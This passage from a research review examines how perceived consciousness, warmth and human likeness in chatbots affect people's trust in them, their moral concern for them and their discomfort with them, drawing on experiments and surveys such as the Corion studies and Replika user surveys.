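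But the humanlike design did not significantly change how conscious, intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about names, emojis and small talk, but it did not test what would happen if people came to see the chatbot as more conscious. It is also risky to treat human likeness as a measure of perceived consciousness, because the chatbot seemed more humanlike without seeming significantly more conscious.

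The results also differed between countries. Humanlike design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, but in Japan trust fell when the chatbot had the humanlike name and writing style without the warmer manner. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that this may be an uncanny valley effect, in which people used to humanlike machines notice where the imitation falls short. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. They did not report asking whether the chatbot felt eerie, so the Japanese participants may instead have found it insincere.

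In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately, which makes the two easier to compare. The 115 participants, mostly students, had more than 2,000 interactions with the chatbot. For about half of the participants, the researchers set its warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

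Raising competence from minimal to maximal increased self-reported trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. The same change in warmth increased it by 0.6, although warmth made the chatbot seem more humanlike and competence did not. Affective empathy, the closest of the four to a display of feeling, also made the chatbot seem more humanlike but had no significant effect on trust. These results fit the ChatGPT experiment well. Making the chatbot seem more humanlike was not necessary to increase trust and did not always increase it.

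Cognitive empathy raised trust by about half a point, but this may not support the good-will premise. The instructions meant to increase cognitive empathy raised perceived competence by 0.8 points and perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.3, so participants may have trusted this version mainly because it gave better answers. The minimal level of competence was also deliberately poor, and most of the increase in trust came from moving from the minimal to the medium level. A company choosing between two good chatbots would probably see a much smaller effect.

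Kadambi and colleagues compared three levels of warmth, so their results can also serve as a limited check for Mori's dip. Trust rose from minimal to medium warmth and then stayed level, with no dip. But participants knew they were talking to an AI, and on average they rated it only around the middle of the human-likeness scale. It may not have seemed human enough to produce the dip Mori predicted.

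All of Kadambi and colleagues' trust results are self-reports. Yazan and colleagues tested behavioural trust by comparing a neutral chatbot with a warm one that opened every answer with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it. They conclude that warmth increases reliance by making people accept incorrect answers. However, the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed significance (p = .057), and it was not significant across all answers (p = .077). The data fit better with a possible small increase in agreement, whether the answer is right or wrong. The warm version did not make people significantly less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

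### Presenting chatbots as companions

Researchers can also change what people believe about a chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video raised ratings of the models' cognitive capacities, such as remembering, and their emotional capacities by about half a point each on a seven-point scale.

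Making people see more of a mind in language models did not raise their self-reported trust in the output. People who saw the companion video gave the output an average trust rating of 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for those who saw the tool video. The other two groups were in between. The companion video may have lowered trust, or the tool video may have raised it by explaining what the models are good for.

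A second experiment nine months later tested whether people would rely on a chatbot's answers. The 470 people in the first experiment had not had to act on anything a chatbot told them. The 604 new participants read a fictitious language model's answers to eight obscure factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then answered the questions themselves. They gave the same answer as the model, called Theta, 77% of the time after the companion video, 74% after the tool video, 75% after the machine video and 76% after no video. The differences were not significant.

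Beliefs about a chatbot's mind could still affect reliance despite this null result. In the second experiment, people who credited language models with more cognitive capacities relied on Theta more. If this link is causal, the half-point increase from the companion video should raise agreement by only one or two percentage points. The estimates for each group were uncertain by about five points either way, so the experiment could rule out a large effect but had little chance of detecting one this small.

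The video did make a difference in one situation, when Theta's answers contradicted themselves, for example by stating that diving at Port Royal was banned and then recommending licensed tours. Everyone relied less on these answers, but people who had watched the machine video relied on them even less, agreeing 57% of the time. Explaining how language models work seems to have made people more alert to poor reasoning, though it didn't reduce how much of a mind they saw in the models.

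Chen and colleagues found no significant link between reliance and the capacities they called emotional. In their second experiment, these capacities were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, so the result bears more on consciousness than on feelings such as joy and fear, at least if people understand self-awareness as a form of consciousness. On that reading, it agrees with the ChatGPT experiment, where perceived consciousness did not increase advice-taking. Neither group of participants is typical of today's heaviest users. Chen and colleagues, for example, excluded people who used language models more than twice a week.

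### Factual and emotional questions

A defender of the good-will premise could object that nearly all of this evidence on reliance concerns trivia. People may want an adviser on a divorce to have feelings without caring whether a source of facts does. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that perceived emotion might matter more than intelligence for advice on relationships or mental health. If so, attributing experience to a chatbot could raise trust in it on emotional questions, even though it seems to lower trust on factual ones.

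Kadambi and colleagues provide the most direct test. They assigned each participant one of four topics, two objective (biology and US history) and two personal (healthy living and relationships). Participants assigned a personal topic saw the chatbot as more humanlike and more able to share their feelings, but they did not trust it more. This is evidence against the simple idea that a chatbot's apparent feelings raise trust once the conversation turns personal.

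However, the objection predicts that warmth and empathy affect trust more when the topic is personal. Comparing average trust across topics doesn't directly test this, because a person could trust a chatbot equally on biology and relationships but for different reasons. Kadambi and colleagues included interactions between topic and these traits in their models, and topics and interactions together explained little additional variation. But with fewer than 30 people for each combination of topic type and experimental condition, they could have missed a moderate difference.

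Moral advice is a harder case, because people might want an adviser to care about the outcome as well as think clearly. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Zhao had 447 people in China talk to a chatbot about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was either warm and supportive or formal and logical. Participants then read a moral dilemma, and the chatbot recommended either accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refusing to cause any harm.

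When no lives were at stake, participants tended to see the warm chatbot as more capable of moral emotion and more trustworthy. In life-or-death dilemmas, they credited the formal chatbot with more moral agency and moral emotion, particularly when it recommended the trade-off. Zhang told Dolan that participants may have read this recommendation as a concern for saving the most lives. If so, people can infer care from what a chatbot recommends as well as from its tone. Designers can't count on emojis and sympathetic phrases to make a chatbot seem well-meaning.

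The experiment supports a limited version of the task explanation, in which the style people trust depends on how serious the decision is. It does not show that perceived feelings cause trust, because the researchers varied the chatbot's style and recommendations rather than people's beliefs about its mind. In a conversation about stress, the warm style may also suggest that the chatbot is competent at comforting someone.

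The studies of moral dilemmas and relationship conversations both collected ratings, so they don't show whether people would be more likely to act on a chatbot's emotional advice if they thought it could feel. This is harder to measure than how often people switch their answers to population questions, because there may be no correct answer and the decision may come weeks later. Researchers could ask someone whether they plan to confront a friend, have a chatbot advise against it, and find out afterwards what the person did. They would also have to vary how conscious the chatbot seems while keeping its advice the same. Otherwise, they would again be unable to separate the effect of a perceived mind from the effect of a better answer.

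## Does attributing consciousness to a chatbot raise moral concern for it?

The evidence on trust doesn't show whether people feel more moral concern for a chatbot that seems conscious, because someone can rely on a chatbot's advice without caring how people treat it. The theories make clearer predictions about concern than about trust. Dyadic morality implies that people who see feelings in a chatbot would mind more when someone is cruel to it. Moral typecasting implies that they would mind less if they saw the chatbot as a moral agent, because agents seem harder to hurt. Mori's hypothesis makes no direct prediction about concern.

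Gray and Wegner argue that machines that seem to feel are unnerving. If so, people may want to switch such a machine off rather than protect it. Perceived feelings would then raise moral concern through sympathy but lower it through unease, and researchers who measured only the net effect might find a small one.

Dyadic morality ties moral concern to the capacity to suffer, which is not quite the same as consciousness. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* separates consciousness from sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Its example is seeing a white wall, which may be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A chatbot that was conscious only in this neutral way could not suffer, so people would have little reason to worry about hurting it. However, people often conflate consciousness with sentience, and the main experiments on moral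 concern have varied sentience or displays of emotion rather than consciousness alone.

### An assistant with feelings, autonomy, both or neither

The most thorough evidence comes from four preregistered experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. The 2,702 participants, all US adults recruited through Prolific, read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations, solves problems and summarizes information.

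One experiment varied only Corion's autonomy, which is closely related to agency. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, then stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. Another experiment varied only sentience. The sentient Corion took intense pleasure in the breeze and stayed content long afterward, while the other version felt nothing. In both experiments, participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues could stop. Two larger experiments combined the descriptions, so that Corion was sentient, autonomous, both or neither.

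Participants rated Corion's mind from 0 to 100. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about the moral treatment of AIs, such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect", and about whether fairness applies to AIs.

In the experiment on sentience alone, the description raised ratings of Corion's mind by about 45 points. Agreement with the statements on moral treatment rose by only a third of a point on the seven-point scale, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054). Agreement that fairness applies to AIs rose significantly, by 0.4 points (p = .036). In both larger experiments, sentience significantly raised both kinds of concern.

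The table gives each effect size in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large. The figures for the two larger experiments are approximate conversions of the published test statistics.

| Effect of the description | Autonomy varied (254 people) | Sentience varied (256 people) | Both varied (741 people) | Both varied (1,451 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience on perceived mind | – | 2.14 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
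| Autonomy on perceived mind | 1.47 | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Sentience on moral treatment | – | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Autonomy on moral treatment | 0.44 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sentience on fairness | – | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Autonomy on fairness | 0.33 | – | 0.1 (not significant) | 0.2 |
| Sentience on perceived threat | – | 0.32 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Autonomy on perceived threat | 0.28 | – | 0.2 | 0.1 |

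Dyadic morality correctly predicts that sentience raises concern, but the increase is small compared with the change in perceived mind. The evidence that sentience raises concern more than autonomy does is also less clear than the paper's abstract implies. Sentience had the larger effect on moral treatment in the experiment with 741 people, but the two effects were nearly equal in the largest experiment, and autonomy had the larger effect in the two smaller ones. In a meta-analysis in the paper, the average effect was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy, but these averages combine concern with ratings of Corion's mind, on which sentience had a much larger effect.

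In the largest experiment, participants showed the least concern after reading about a Corion with neither autonomy nor feelings. Reading about a Corion with both did not produce significantly more concern than reading about one with only one of them. This fits poorly with dyadic morality, under which adding feelings to an autonomous AI should make a large difference to how people view it.

### Do people care less about an AI that acts for itself?

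Autonomy raised support for the moral treatment of AIs in all three experiments that varied it. If typecasting means that any kind of agency lowers concern, these results contradict it. Autonomy may have raised concern because people infer feelings from independent behavior and respond to those feelings. When the researchers described Corion as autonomous and didn't mention sentience, participants rated it about 30 points more sentient than the version without autonomy.

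Typecasting is about moral agents, though, and a machine that reads about wind has done nothing good or evil. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) provides a better test because it includes moral behavior. It uses a conjoint experiment, a market research method in which people choose between pairs of options with randomly varied features. Researchers can estimate from these choices how much each feature matters.

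The 1,163 US participants compared 13 pairs of "artificial beings" and chose which being in each pair would be more morally wrong to harm. Each description covered seven of 11 features, such as how much the being expressed emotions, cooperated with humans or acted without human control. The researchers wrote about expressing emotions rather than feeling them, so that people who think machines can't feel could still answer.

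All 11 features affected which being participants chose. The table shows how much more often they chose a being that had each feature to a great extent than one that lacked it. For the body, it compares a humanlike body with none.

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
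| Has a humanlike body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |

The strong effect of expressing emotions fits dyadic morality. But acting on moral judgments, which makes a being a moral agent, mattered at least as much. Typecasting predicts that people would worry less about harming a moral agent, just as they gave imaginary pain tablets to the Dalai Lama. Ladak and colleagues also cite an experiment by Swiderska and Küster in which people credited robots with more capacity for feeling when the robots' intentions were benevolent than when they were malevolent or neutral. Typecasting predicts the opposite. People may instead take moral goodness in a machine as a sign that it can be hurt.

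The conjoint experiment doesn't measure how much people care about any of these beings. Participants had to choose one from every pair, so even someone who thought no machine could be wronged would have picked the more deserving of two machines. A feature can therefore have a large effect on these choices but a small effect on how much people care.

The results suggest that a chatbot's sympathetic manner can partly make up for its lack of a body. Participants were also 8 to 12 points more likely to choose a being made for companionship than one made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments. People would therefore probably feel more concern for Replika than for a customer service bot that writes in the same way.

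### Feeling threatened by an AI and caring about it

Four of the five most influential features in the conjoint experiment concern how well the being treats people. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as threatening and so grant them moral consideration only if their intentions seem good. If they are right, people might have little concern for a chatbot whose feelings were obvious but hostile. The experiment did not test this, because participants read that a being expressed emotions but not which ones.

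The Corion experiments measured perceived threat by participants' agreement with three statements that AIs may harm people, including future generations. Autonomy raised agreement in all three experiments that varied it, although by only about a tenth of a standard deviation in the largest. Sentience raised it significantly only in the experiment that varied sentience alone and didn't mention autonomy. Participants in that experiment rated the sentient Corion about 37 points more autonomous than the version without feelings, so they may have felt threatened by the autonomy they had inferred.

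*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* also offers this explanation, which is plausible but not certain. The researchers note that they ran the 741-person experiment after ChatGPT's release, when news coverage of AI had changed. Their results on support for banning advanced AI were even less stable. Sentience raised support in one experiment, lowered it in the next and had no effect in the last.

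Autonomy raised both perceived threat and moral concern, so people who feel more threatened by AI don't necessarily care less about how others treat it. An employee might believe AI will take her job and still think it wrong to torment an AI that could suffer. However, these experiments can't rule out that perceived threat limits concern without eliminating it.

None of these experiments measured eeriness. The conjoint results suggest that it doesn't suppress concern much, since emotional expression and a humanlike body, the two features most closely associated with uncanny machines, both made people more reluctant to harm a being. But participants only read about the bodies, which may have produced little eeriness. To find out whether eeriness reduces concern, researchers would have to measure both in the same people.

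### ChatGPT, a robot puppy and an ant

Corion and the artificial beings were invented, but *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) asked 975 US adults about 14 real AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a river and a corporation. Each participant saw a picture and a short description of 13 of them. For each one, they rated from 0 to 100 how capable it was of feeling pain and pleasure, how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserved. The researchers averaged the last two ratings into a score for moral patiency, the extent to which something can be wronged.

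Participants thought ChatGPT could feel about as much as a rock but gave it more moral patiency, so perceived feelings can't be the only source of moral concern. All 14 AIs scored below an ant on both experience (the capacity to feel) and moral patiency. Jennie, a robot puppy, scored highest of the AIs, with 17 for experience and 36 for moral patiency.

Among the AIs, ten extra points of perceived experience went with 4.3 more points of moral patiency, while ten extra points of perceived agency went with only 2.0 more. This supports dyadic morality's emphasis on feelings, although experience and agency together explained only 18% of the variation in moral patiency. The positive link with agency again goes against a broad reading of typecasting. The AI that participants held most morally responsible, a Tesla with self-driving software, was also among the four they thought it most wrong to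 harm.

The comparison between chatbots gives the theory less support. Participants attributed slightly more experience to Replika than to ChatGPT, but not significantly more moral patiency. The difference in experience may have been too small to matter. The four AIs with the highest moral patiency all had bodies, which is consistent with the conjoint experiment. Concern about damaging someone's property might explain part of the Tesla's score, though the researchers judged this unlikely after further analysis.

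Better technology may not make people much more likely to attribute feelings to AI. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ladak and Caviola had 3,455 people imagine future AIs that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, people thought these AIs were about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. Ratings were higher when experts said the AI was conscious, when it had a body, and when participants formed an emotional connection with it.

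Participants disagreed more than the average suggests, with many rating the most advanced AIs very low and many others very high. If moral concern follows perceived consciousness, two people could watch someone abuse the same chatbot and disagree about whether it was cruel or harmless. Ladak and Caviola expect such views to diverge further as AIs improve.

### What the public says about protecting AI

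*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports early results from the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which uses representative samples of Americans. In the survey, 55.7% agreed that AIs in general deserve respect, and 71.1% agreed that sentient AIs do. This difference fits the prediction that sentience matters. But more than half of respondents favored respect for AIs in general, even though only a small minority thought that any current AI was sentient. Some of them may have meant only that people should be polite to AIs.

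The survey also asked how much moral concern people felt for 11 kinds of AI. They felt the most for exact digital copies of human brains and for humanlike robots, and the least for AI characters in video games. A video game character can beg convincingly for its life, so displays of feeling evidently aren't enough to raise much moral concern. Players know the pleas are part of the game, and chatbot users may treat a chatbot's declarations of feeling the same way.

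When Pauketat and colleagues ran the AIMS survey in late 2024, participants from Prolific expressed less moral concern for AI than a nationally representative sample. Demographic differences explained very little of the gap. The Corion and conjoint experiments both used Prolific, so they may underestimate public concern. Sampling from Prolific is less likely to distort the estimated effects of the descriptions, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but those effects could still differ in a more concerned population.

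In the representative sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Support for a ban is a poor measure of moral concern, since people might want one to prevent machines from suffering, out of fear of what the machines would do, or both. The Sentience Institute's November 2026 survey found Americans more worried about AI but less concerned about AI welfare, which suggests that fear and moral concern can move in opposite directions.

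### How people treat chatbots in practice

People may be polite to a chatbot out of habit even if they believe it feels nothing, and those who express concern for chatbots in a survey may forget that concern when one makes a mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations. Users were blunt in 81.5% of them, giving terse commands without softening them or acknowledging the AI's work. They were neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6% and rude in 0.9%.

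Most users neither abuse chatbots nor treat them with much courtesy. People who type blunt commands like "fix this" are probably thinking about the task, not trying to be cruel. According to research cited in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), politeness declines over the course of an interaction, and it declines faster with AI than between humans. Users may start out as polite as they would be with a person and stop when it makes no difference.

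Outright mistreatment also seems to be rare. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analyzed 777,000 English conversations from 2023, mostly from a site where people compare AI models. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that 0.9% of users' messages mistreated the assistant. Besides cruelty, this figure includes sexual coercion and attempts to make the model ignore its rules. People who make such attempts needn't have any view about the chatbot's feelings.

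Zeng and colleagues also found that users were more likely to be hostile right after the assistant had apologized. If an apology makes a chatbot seem to have feelings, dyadic morality predicts less hostility after one. But chatbots usually apologize when they have made a mistake or the user is already annoyed, so frustration more likely explains the hostility. Models that apologized more received less hostility after their replies.

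The rate of harassment ranged from 0.54% of conversations for an early version of Claude to 7.21% for a small open model. Much of this variation between models appeared in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so how people treat a chatbot seems to depend heavily on who uses it and why. Zeng and colleagues did not ask users whether they saw a mind in the chatbot, so we can't tell from their data whether those who did were kinder.

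Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating a spiderlike, two-legged or humanoid robot. They concluded that a robot's human likeness determines whether people extend moral consideration to it, while people's wider moral values shape how they reason about it. Less progressive participants tended to talk about the character of the person doing the harm. Pizarro and colleagues described this reaction, which need not involve any concern for the robot.

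Some users seem to care about the chatbot itself. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which Replika users felt guilty about causing their chatbot's "death" by deleting the app, or about not giving it enough emotional support. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* points out that a user may sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious and still feel guilty after insulting one. Surveys of explicit beliefs alone would miss the perception behind this reaction.

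Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* reports that Anthropic announced a ban in October 2026 on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, though it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. TechSpot reported that December that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models trained to think their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

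### Why concern changes less than perceived mind

Part of the contrast in the Corion experiments comes from the method. Participants who have just read that Corion feels intense pleasure will naturally say so when asked about its feelings, so their answers partly measure whether they read the text. They formed their views on how people should treat machines long before the experiment, and a page about a fictional assistant is unlikely to change those views by two standard deviations.

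The questions also differed in scope, because participants rated Corion's mind but the statements on concern were about "robots/AIs" in general. Someone could be certain that Corion suffers and that its boss is a bully without becoming more concerned about robot vacuum cleaners or ChatGPT. The experiments therefore tested whether perceiving feelings in one AI makes people care more about all AIs, which is a much harder test than dyadic morality requires.

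In the experiment on sentience alone, Corion's perceived sentience rose by 63 points. If the link between experience and moral patiency that Ladak and colleagues found among real AIs were causal and held over this range, moral patiency should rise by about 27 points out of 100. Support for moral treatment rose by the equivalent of about 6. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and none of the real AIs scored anywhere near 63 for experience. Still, one would expect a shortfall this large if most of the concern for Corion did not extend to AIs in general.

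Disbelief is another possible reason. People who doubt that even a perfect imitation of a human would be conscious may not really believe in a sentient office assistant. They can accept the description during the questionnaire, as they would accept a talking animal in a story, but answer the moral questions based on what they think real machines are like. This explanation overlaps with the one about general questions, since participants could more easily use their beliefs about real AIs when the questions weren't about Corion.

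But disbelief probably isn't the main reason. An assistant that switches itself on and chooses its own tasks is easier to believe in than one that enjoys a breeze, yet in the largest experiment autonomy changed concern about as little as sentience did. The Delta-Cray supercomputer was no more believable than Corion, but people still reported far more unease when they read that it had feelings. That experiment was small and measured unease rather than moral concern, but participants were reacting to the machine they had just read about. Ladak, Harris and Anthis also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people gave robots more moral consideration when the robots were described as able to feel.

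People may also withhold concern from a chatbot because it is a machine, whatever its mind is like, much as some people put humans above animals simply for being human. In Ladak and colleagues' survey, AIs scored 17.7 points lower on moral patiency than other things in a statistical model with agency and experience set to zero for both. How strongly this suggests a bias against machines depends on what the AIs were compared with. The model predicts a moral patiency of 32.5 for something that isn't an AI and has no mind, but the rock in the survey scored only 12. The river, which people saw as mindless but very wrong to harm, probably raised the estimate.

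A fixed bias against machines, if it exists, would lower moral concern for them at every level of perceived feeling, but concern would still rise as perceived feeling rose. In the same survey, an extra point of perceived experience went with a slightly larger increase in moral patiency for AIs than for everything else. Bias can help explain why ChatGPT ranks below an ant, but the general wording of the questions better explains why Corion's feelings made so little difference.

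## When does a chatbot that seems conscious or humanlike cause discomfort?

Suppose someone has talked to Replika every evening for a month and begins to think it has feelings. If Gray and Wegner are right, the chatbot should start to unnerve her, because she doesn't expect a machine to feel. If Mori is right, it should repel her only if it seems almost, but not quite, human. Or she may enjoy its company more, since most people would rather have a friend who can care about them.

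In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) compare the third possibility with the common assumption that conscious, humanlike AI is disturbing. They conclude that "the results suggest the opposite" of that assumption, but their data support a narrower claim.

### Replika users and people who had never used it

In January and February 2023, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular Replika users, found through a Reddit forum about the app, and 135 people who did not use companion chatbots. The non-users read a short explanation of Replika, looked at pictures of its interface and imagined using it. Both groups answered on scales from 1 to 7, which for comfort ran from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable".

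| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort if the chatbot really had emotions | 5.46 | 3.05 |
| How good it would be if it became a living being | 5.69 | 2.78 |
| How good it would be to depend on it a lot | 3.91 | 2.29 |
| Perceived human likeness | 4.33 | 2.99 |
| Perceived consciousness | 4.00 | 3.01 |
| Perceived experience | 3.60 | 1.96 |
| Perceived agency | 3.61 | 3.91 |

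On the question about real emotions, users most often answered 7 and non-users most often answered 1. The two groups also disagreed about whether a relationship with Replika helps or harms someone's social interactions, close relationships and self-esteem. Guingrich and Graziano averaged these three ratings to measure perceived social benefit. Users averaged about 5.2, on the helpful side, and non-users about 3.9, just below neutral.

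Within each group, however, people who saw more consciousness in Replika also saw more social benefit in it (r = .44 among users and .28 among non-users). Perceived experience and agency had similar correlations with benefit, and human likeness had the highest, at .52 among users and .50 among non-users. Among users, human likeness was also the only one of the four that added much to the prediction when the others were included. Removing it from the statistical model reduced the explained variation in benefit from 26% to 17%, while removing consciousness made no difference.

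The written answers suggest that non-users disapproved of chatbot relationships because they thought chatbots had no mind. One wrote, "It's a sad world we live in if these things are for real." Others called the relationships artificial, or suitable only for people who can't make real friends. This disapproval is almost the reverse of the unease Gray and Wegner describe, which comes from perceiving a mind in a machine.

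### A negative average and a positive slope

Non-users had a poor opinion of Replika on average, but those who thought it was more conscious tended to have a better opinion of it. These findings are compatible, because they may have disliked it less than other non-users did without actually liking it.

The published averages and regression slopes allow a rough estimate of the perceived benefit at each level of perceived consciousness.

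| Estimated social benefit, from 1 to 7 | Sees no consciousness (1) | Average member | Sees full consciousness (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Non-users | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

A non-user who thought Replika was fully conscious would expect about as much benefit as a user who thought it had no consciousness. Users rated its consciousness one point higher than non-users did. At these slopes, that difference accounts for only about 0.2 points of the 1.25-point gap in benefit between the groups, so most of the gap must have some other cause.

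One likely cause is self-selection. People who try a companion chatbot and find it creepy tend to stop using it and are unlikely to spend time on a forum for its fans, so a survey of regular users leaves out many of the people who would have reported discomfort. Non-users have to predict how they would feel about something they have never tried, which people often do poorly. When asked to imagine that a chatbot "really" has emotions, they may also think of science fiction more than of a conversation with Replika.

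The most serious limitation is that the positive correlations are with social benefit. The survey doesn't report whether people who saw more consciousness in Replika felt more comfortable with it, and someone can think a chatbot is good for her self-esteem and still find it eerie. The correlations also compare different people, whereas Gray and Wegner's account concerns how a person reacts when a machine seems to feel more than they expected. Enthusiasts may rate everything about a chatbot highly, including its mind and its benefits, even if a sudden sign of real feeling would unnerve them.

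The survey shows that discomfort at the idea of a chatbot with feelings is far from universal. It also makes it doubtful that seeing chatbots as conscious generally turns people against them, since even among non-users, people who saw chatbots as more conscious tended to view them more favorably.

### Uneasiness among people who use chatbots heavily

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked about discomfort more directly in *Digital Companionship*, which surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users who had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Replika users rated their chatbot as far more sentient than ChatGPT users did (5.43 versus 2.14), but they reported no more uneasiness toward it (1.72 versus 1.92) and significantly less fear (1.02 versus 1.90). For comparison, Replika users rated their love for it at 6.61 on the emotion questions.

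The estimate for uneasiness is uncertain, but the standard errors make it unlikely that Replika users were more than about half a point more uneasy than ChatGPT users. The two groups differed by more than three points in perceived sentience, so if seeing feelings in a chatbot reliably unnerved people, the difference in uneasiness should have been larger.

These users were also self-selected, and Replika users had more positive attitudes toward AI than ChatGPT users and were more inclined to see humanlike qualities in technology generally. Perceived sentience could still have made Replika users slightly uneasy, with their affection for the chatbot outweighing this effect. But the comparison does show that heavy users can attribute a good deal of feeling to a chatbot without being very uneasy about it.

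### How much warmth is too much

An experiment can avoid self-selection by assigning people to chatbots at random. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their study, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of the language model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted it in different amounts to create five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have had experiences, expressed simulated emotion, and told users more about "themselves" as the conversations went on.

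On average, people rated the two warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100. The warm versions also seemed 11 points more conscious and left people in a slightly better mood. But a moderately warm version did best, and people liked the warmest one less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, and suggest that emotion or claims of lived experience may put people off when they exceed what people expect from something that isn't human.

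The comparison to the uncanny valley is reasonable, but the results don't establish a valley. The experiment measured engagement and liking rather than eeriness, and people can prefer a moderate amount of warmth without finding more of it uncanny. Mori's curve also rises again as something becomes fully human, and the experiment had no version beyond the warmest that could show this second rise. The warmest version also isn't necessarily the most humanlike, since a person who was very affectionate toward a stranger would be off-putting too. Garbled replies don't explain the drop, because the researchers checked that the text remained coherent at every level.

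A chatbot can evidently upset people by being too cold as well as too warm. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to the model. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

Kishnani's MIT master's thesis, *An Empirical Study on Human Perceptions of AI-Generated Text and Images* (2025), tests more directly for the uncanny valley in text. Sixty people each conversed with a real person, a GPT-4 model instructed to talk like a human, or one instructed to seem almost human. Participants rated the almost-human version least likeable, and Kishnani concludes that the uncanny valley exists even in text alone.

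But participants also rated the almost-human version as the least humanlike, so the chatbot they liked least was the one that seemed least human to them. This result would be expected if likeability simply rose with human likeness. To find a dip in likeability, the experiment would have needed a plainly mechanical chatbot that people found less humanlike but more likeable. Studies of robots have the same limitation when they test only one side of the curve. The questionnaire results also concern likeability rather than eeriness.

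Discomfort with humanlike chatbots may occur in some settings but be uncommon overall. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, report that humanlike cues sometimes backfire by seeming uncanny, making angry people angrier or frustrating experienced users. They also describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, in which humanlike cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on people's social responses. That average combines attitudes, feelings, trust and behavior, so it could hide some eeriness. Still, it suggests that most humanlike cues in text don't worsen how people respond.

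### Feelings or agency

The best evidence that apparent feelings are more unnerving than apparent agency comes from studies that used written descriptions, such as those of the Delta-Cray supercomputer and of Appel and colleagues' robots. *Mind-Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2022) reports that Taylor and colleagues found a similar pattern for smart speakers in 2020. That finding is more relevant to chatbots, because a smart speaker converses but has no face or limbs.

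The Replika survey fits one part of Gray and Wegner's explanation well. Non-users rated the chatbot 3.91 for agency but only 1.96 for experience, so they apparently expected it to be better at thinking than at feeling, and they were uncomfortable with the idea that it might really have emotions. Users rated its agency about the same as non-users did and its experience much higher, yet they were comfortable with that idea.

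Gray and Wegner could reply that users have come to expect feelings from Replika, so these no longer violate their expectations. This is plausible, but it makes the account less useful for predicting reactions to chatbots, because researchers would need to know what someone expected before they could say whether a display of emotion would disturb them. For example, one person might find the message "I missed you today" sweet, while another might close the app.

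The survey also had no question about how people would feel about a chatbot that really made plans or acted on its own. They might have found such a chatbot equally disturbing, just as Corion's autonomy made AI seem slightly more threatening. So for language-model chatbots, the claim that feelings cause more discomfort than agency is still mostly extrapolated from descriptions of other machines.

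### Getting used to a chatbot

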